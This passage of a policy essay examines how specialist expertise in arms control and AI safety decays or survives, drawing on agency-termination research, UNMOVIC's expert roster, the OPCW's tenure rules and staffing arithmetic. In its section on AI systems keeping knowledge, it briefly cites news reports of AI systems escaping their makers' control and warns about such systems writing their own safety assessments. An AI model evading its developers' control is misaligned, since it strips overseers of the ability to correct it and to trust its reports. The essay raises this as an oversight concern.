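Agencies that limit how many leaders can come from one party are nearly always run by a board. Being run by a board halves an agency's expected lifetime, so the net benefit of party limits is smaller than it looks. Congress also chooses which agencies to shield. Lewis controlled for the politics at the time of each agency's founding, but the shielded agencies may still have had more political support from the start.

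ACDA, which lasted 38 years, was created by law, but its director had no fixed term. Lewis argues that shielding an agency from presidential control helps it survive because the agency stays closer to what the middle of Congress wants, which gives Congress less reason to close it. But ACDA also faced a threat from Congress, where its most powerful enemy, Helms, chaired a Senate committee. A fixed term would have done little against him, although it might have kept ACDA's leadership steadier under Reagan.

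Fixed terms now give agency leaders less protection. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that President Trump had lawfully dismissed a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. The ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent that had stopped presidents from removing the heads of independent agencies at will, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court did not let Trump dismiss a Federal Reserve official, as the National Constitution Center explains in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*. A new agency for arms control or AI would probably be covered by the FTC ruling. Congress could still give it a statute, a budget line and a specialist career system, but could not count on its leaders keeping their jobs under a president who disliked them.

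*Political Learning from Rare Events* (Carpenter and Lewis, 2004) found that American agencies were least likely to close when the government was short of money. Carpenter and Lewis attribute this to the cost of closing an agency. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) identified political turnover as one of the main causes of closure. British ministers have also tended to close agencies that their predecessors set up, whether or not those agencies met their targets. AISI's survival under two new prime ministers is therefore an encouraging sign.

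These studies count closures, so they miss agencies that stay open but lose their staff. The State Department's strategic stability office shrank from 14 people to four without closing. CAISSI, the American AI testing centre, may be in a similar position. In November 2026 it still had no permanent head, and it had a new instruction to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings, while others think that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and perhaps money.

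ACDA's defenders also wanted access to the White House, but written into law. An informal arrangement gives CAISI's staff no right to be heard, and a president can easily end it.

### Waiting for work

The United Nations inspectorate for Iraq, UNMOVIC, is the best evidence on rosters because it twice had to wait for work. In the Arms Control Association's *The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, the verification scholar Trevor Findlay reports that it had a budget of about $12 million a year, a headquarters staff of 60 and a roster of 383 experts, 33 of whom were also on the staff. That is about $31,000 a year for each expert on the roster, and the budget also paid for all of the headquarters' other work.

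During the first wait, which lasted about three years, UNMOVIC picked priority sites, studied its predecessor's records, and trained mixed teams so that nuclear, biological, chemical and missile leads would not end up in separate files. This preparation helped it start work within weeks once the Security Council demanded inspections.

The second wait began after the 2003 invasion, when few governments expected to send UNMOVIC back. *Preserving UNMOVIC* (Findlay 2004) described the commission as "in limbo" and its remaining tasks as "hardly a long-term occupation". Its commissioners worried that more expert staff would resign, according to UN News' *Iraq*. The roster had kept people ready until then, but it began to fail once they stopped expecting to be called.

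After UNMOVIC closed in 2007, its former spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, told The Herald that the trained experts had cost the organisation nothing from day to day, which means they received no retainer. He also said the roster would "wither". A small annual payment with a compulsory refresher course might keep members longer, but there seems to be no example in this field to judge from. The roster also needed headquarters staff who knew whom to call and kept the training going. If a government funded only the list of names, it would save most of the money but probably lose most of the benefit.

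The alternative is to borrow inspectors when a crisis starts. An article in Disarmament Diplomacy, a British journal, warned that such teams would have uneven training and no experience working together, and that delays and suspicions of bias would be hard to avoid.

Seismologists waited longer for a treaty. From 1976, an international Group of Scientific Experts spent 20 years working out how a network of stations could verify a nuclear test ban that governments had not yet agreed. Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary throughout, according to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna. He also directed NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, for most of that time. Scientists like him could wait because their institutes employed them for other reasons.

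Fellowships can also train people during a lull. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, runs a program to train future arms control negotiators. In *Negotiating Stability*, Cortino (2025) describes spending a year in the program studying the 2002 Moscow Treaty, which he used to draw lessons about AI in nuclear command systems. Such a program teaches people about past agreements more cheaply than a negotiation would, but it does not employ them afterwards.

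Specialists can also survive by moving to topics that get more political attention. Gross, in *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, points out that arms control scholars who presented their work as non-proliferation kept their funding and influence through the 1990s and 2000s. He advises experts to attach themselves to problems that already worry politicians. This is sound advice for staying employed, but it puts their expertise at risk, because people who move to export controls or smuggling networks stop practising arms limitation. The two AI institutes have both replaced "Safety" in their names with words that ministers preferred, which need not matter if their testers still do the same work.

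### What a higher conversion rate is worth

Funders of fellowships like to report how many people they have placed. The staffing formula, under which a group settles at its yearly recruits divided by its attrition rate, shows why the conversion rate deserves as much attention. Suppose that a fellowship places 20 people a year and that 10 per cent of the field's experts leave each year. If a fifth of the fellows move into lasting posts, the scheme can sustain

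20 × 0.2 / 0.1 = 40 experts

If three fifths do, it can sustain 120. TechCongress, where 24 per cent of fellows join congressional staff, is near the lower figure. The AAAS science fellowships, at 40 to 50 per cent, lie between the two, though that figure includes policy work of every kind.

At the lower rate, the scheme would have to take 60 fellows a year to sustain 120 experts, and even that might fail, because the conversion rate depends on the number of posts as well as the quality of the fellows. If offices have only four openings a year, a scheme that trebles its intake still adds four experts, and its conversion rate falls from 20 per cent to about 7. Most of the extra money would go on training people for other careers. A funder who wants more experts may do better to pay for posts, or to persuade a department to create them.

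Now suppose that all intake stops for four years, the length of a presidential term. What is left of the 120 depends heavily on how people leave:

| Terms of employment | Experts left after four years without recruits |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent leave each year | 79 |
| 30 per cent leave each year | 29 |
| Everyone leaves after exactly seven years | 51 |
| Everyone leaves after exactly two years | 0 |

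The top two rows are 120 × 0.9⁴ and 120 × 0.7⁴. In the seven-year row, the only people left are the three sevenths of the group who had served less than three years when the intake stopped. The group keeps these 51 members, who are its newest, and loses everyone who remembers how it began. The last row describes a team on two-year contracts, like some of AISI's, if nobody gets a permanent post.

Recovery takes much longer than the gap. If the fellowship restarts at its old rate of 12 lasting recruits a year and attrition stays at 10 per cent, the group needs nearly 14 years to climb from 79 to 110. Keeping people during the gap would be better. Bridge funding that cut attrition from 10 to 5 per cent would leave 98 experts after four years. Hiring five or six newcomers a year would have about the same effect on the total, but they would need teaching while the teachers were leaving.

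### Where AI differs

Researchers already borrow heavily from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews proposals for AI agreements modelled on the INF Treaty, START and the chemical and biological weapons conventions. Four differences between the two fields affect whether AI security expertise would decay as arms control expertise did. Some make a similar decay more likely, and others make it less likely.

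Private demand for AI skills is enormous, but companies had little use for people who could confirm that an object was a warhead, so a verification specialist who left the government usually left the subject. Someone who leaves AISI for OpenAI or an independent evaluator still works on AI. Private demand therefore makes a country less likely to lose the general skill, but it makes the government more likely to lose its share of the people who have it, because companies can outbid it every year, not only when budgets are tight. The 30 per cent attrition rate in the example above is plausible for a team whose members could multiply their pay by leaving.

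A large private workforce would also make a reserve roster easier to fill than UNMOVIC's, although many of the people on it would work for the companies they had to inspect. Private demand does little to support work on verifying agreements, because companies have no reason to pay for it. That specialism looks most like nuclear arms control and could disappear in the same way.

AI knowledge also goes out of date faster than knowledge of weapons. A missile stays in service for decades, so an inspector's knowledge of it stays useful, but an AI evaluator who missed two years of new models would have to relearn much of the job. Suppose that a fifth of what an idle evaluator knows goes out of date each year. After four years, the 79 remaining experts would have about 41 per cent of the current knowledge they would have had with practice, equivalent to about 32 fully current people. The figure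 of a fifth is invented, but it illustrates why paying AI experts to wait would preserve little expertise unless they had models to test.

When knowledge goes out of date quickly, newcomers can catch up with veterans sooner, so losing the first generation to retirement matters less and rebuilding takes less time. This applies to testing AI models, but not to drafting a definition that two governments will read alike or designing an inspection that both will accept, where a lesson from 1987 can still be useful.

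Government expertise in AI security is more likely to decay because companies hold the systems. The United States owns its warheads, so its weapons scientists had work whatever happened in diplomacy. Government AI evaluators can practise on openly published models, but those are seldom the most powerful. For other models they need the developer's permission, and AISI's loss of access in September 2026 showed how quickly that can lapse. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that the leading laboratories can alter global security faster than states can design rules. Specialists may therefore find that the technology has changed before anyone votes on the rule they prepared.

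Today's evaluators have work because governments worry about the models themselves. There is no major AI treaty whose end could empty an office, as the end of the INF Treaty helped to empty the strategic stability office, so in that respect expertise is less likely to decay. But without a treaty, nobody has a quota of inspections to fill. New START gave American inspectors 18 visits a year, while the voluntary pact that Trump asked AI companies for in September 2026 relies on "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News reports that his administration has not said how it will monitor the pact.

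For verification, the danger is that the skill never forms. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that many of the ideal methods for checking an AI agreement are not yet feasible. They are hopeful because they think access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often replace the missing technology. But access requires inspectors, who need places to train. The New START teams could rehearse at American bomber bases, while AI inspectors would need a company or a government laboratory to lend them a data centre. A funder could arrange that now, without waiting for a treaty.

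### Could AI systems keep the knowledge?

A government might care less about losing experts if models can do their work. Models already complete AISI's simulated network attack faster than skilled people, so cyber evaluators are no longer the only source of one of the skills they are paid for. A small team with good models could probably do work that once needed a large one, which would reduce the effect of a hiring freeze.

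Models could also make old records usable. When UNMOVIC closed, its staff left a compendium of about 1,400 pages and an archive whose boxes would stretch for 1.5 kilometres. The Herald reported that the Security Council proposed to lock the archive away for at least 60 years because it holds instructions for making anthrax weapons and nerve agents. No successor could realistically read it all. A model inside a secure building could search it and answer an inspector's questions in seconds, including ones nobody had thought to index. A model could do the same with the negotiating records that ACDA's lawyers kept.

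An AI model's broad knowledge would also help. Buchanan told The Herald that UNMOVIC had once sent some of the world's finest weapons inspectors to an Iraqi plant that supposedly made single-cell protein for food. Protein specialists would have seen within five minutes that the layout was wrong for that. A model trained on the literature about both weapons and protein production might have prompted the team to question the layout before the visit.

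Models learn mainly from what people write down, though, so they would miss the tacit knowledge of negotiators and inspectors. Staff could close some of that gap by talking through decisions with a model as they made them, but this would also create a store of secrets that a rival would want to steal.

An institute that kept its expertise in a company's model, reached over the internet, would have the same problem as one that depended on a single funder. It could lose that expertise as suddenly as AISI lost access to Anthropic's. It could protect itself by keeping its own copy of an openly published model, though that model would be weaker.

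Evaluators could also be replaced by the systems they are supposed to judge. ABC News describes alarming reports in 2026 of AI systems escaping their makers' control. A government that let such systems write its safety assessments would still need people who could tell when an assessment was wrong.

Those people usually learn by doing simpler work as junior staff, and that is the work models are likeliest to take over. The OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, had a similar problem when it carried out fewer inspections during and after the Covid-19 pandemic, which gave its junior inspectors fewer chances to gain experience, according to OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). An institute that handed routine testing to models would need to set aside some of it for trainees, and to defend that choice to an auditor who saw it only as duplication.

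### The case for turnover

Permanent bodies have faults too, and the nuclear record contains good examples. These faults have been left out of the argument so far, which has treated every departure as a loss.

Some permanent institutions outlive their purpose. In 2004 the arms control bureau took up missile defence and the International Criminal Court to justify its existence. Findlay wanted to preserve UNMOVIC but admitted that it did not have enough work to keep it busy for long. Permanent staff may also keep doing the work they know after the problem has changed. The OPCW's early inspectors mostly watched countries destroy declared chemical weapons, while their successors have had to investigate hidden programmes and assassination attempts, which requires different people.

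A standing body is also hard to keep up to date, as an article in Disarmament Diplomacy conceded while arguing for one. This objection is strongest in AI, where an evaluator hired permanently in 2023 who had not trained a model since might be less useful in 2026 than a newcomer straight from a laboratory. The National Academies wanted even the nuclear consortia to be able to take up new technologies after a grant had begun.

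Regulators can also come to favour the people they regulate. An AI institute depends on companies for access, recruits from them and loses staff to them. Long service could increase this risk if the same few officials deal with the same few companies for decades. It could also reduce the risk if officials who plan to stay do not need to please a future employer. The nuclear record doesn't show which effect is stronger, because the government owned the weapons laboratories and was their customer as well as their overseer.

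The best evidence on turnover comes from the OPCW, because it has tried a strict limit for long enough to see the results. In 2023 its seven-year rule removed 35 inspectors, 21 of them team leaders, while the juniors who should have succeeded them were short of practice. Its member states have responded by loosening the rule without giving it up:

- The director-general may rehire former inspectors for up to three years after a break, to fill at most a fifth of inspector posts. Member states have authorised this in five decisions since 2014.
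- Up to ten staff may stay beyond their seven years, one year at a time, for at most three years.
- Former staff may compete for up to 20 other designated posts and serve a second seven-year term, normally after three years away, as OPCW (2025) decided.

The OPCW still calls itself a "non-career organisation". Its members evidently value turnover, since they could have abolished the limit on tenure and did not. They have also found they need a way to bring back experienced staff, and have had to renew it every two or three years. They will review the inspectors' rule in 2026 and the wider one in 2027.

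ACDA deliberately mixed visiting scientists with career specialists who knew the treaties. In *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization*, Goodby and Koplow (2021) credit part of the agency's success to the scientists, who came on loan from universities for renewable two-year terms and brought current knowledge of chemistry, biology and physics. Goodby, a former arms control negotiator, admires the agency, but he and Koplow also record its repeated purges by appointees hostile to arms control. They want a new agency with a career track for specialists, covering cyber weapons and AI as well as nuclear arms.

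AI institutes could divide their posts in the same way, by how quickly each skill goes out of date. People who test the newest models could come from companies and universities for two or three years and then return. People who design verification, draft rules, handle classified intelligence and know why the last agreement took the form it did would need permanent posts and a path to senior rank. Some of AISI's leaders have been on the shorter terms, which is defensible while the field is so young but would be harder to defend if they left in a year when the government had stopped hiring.
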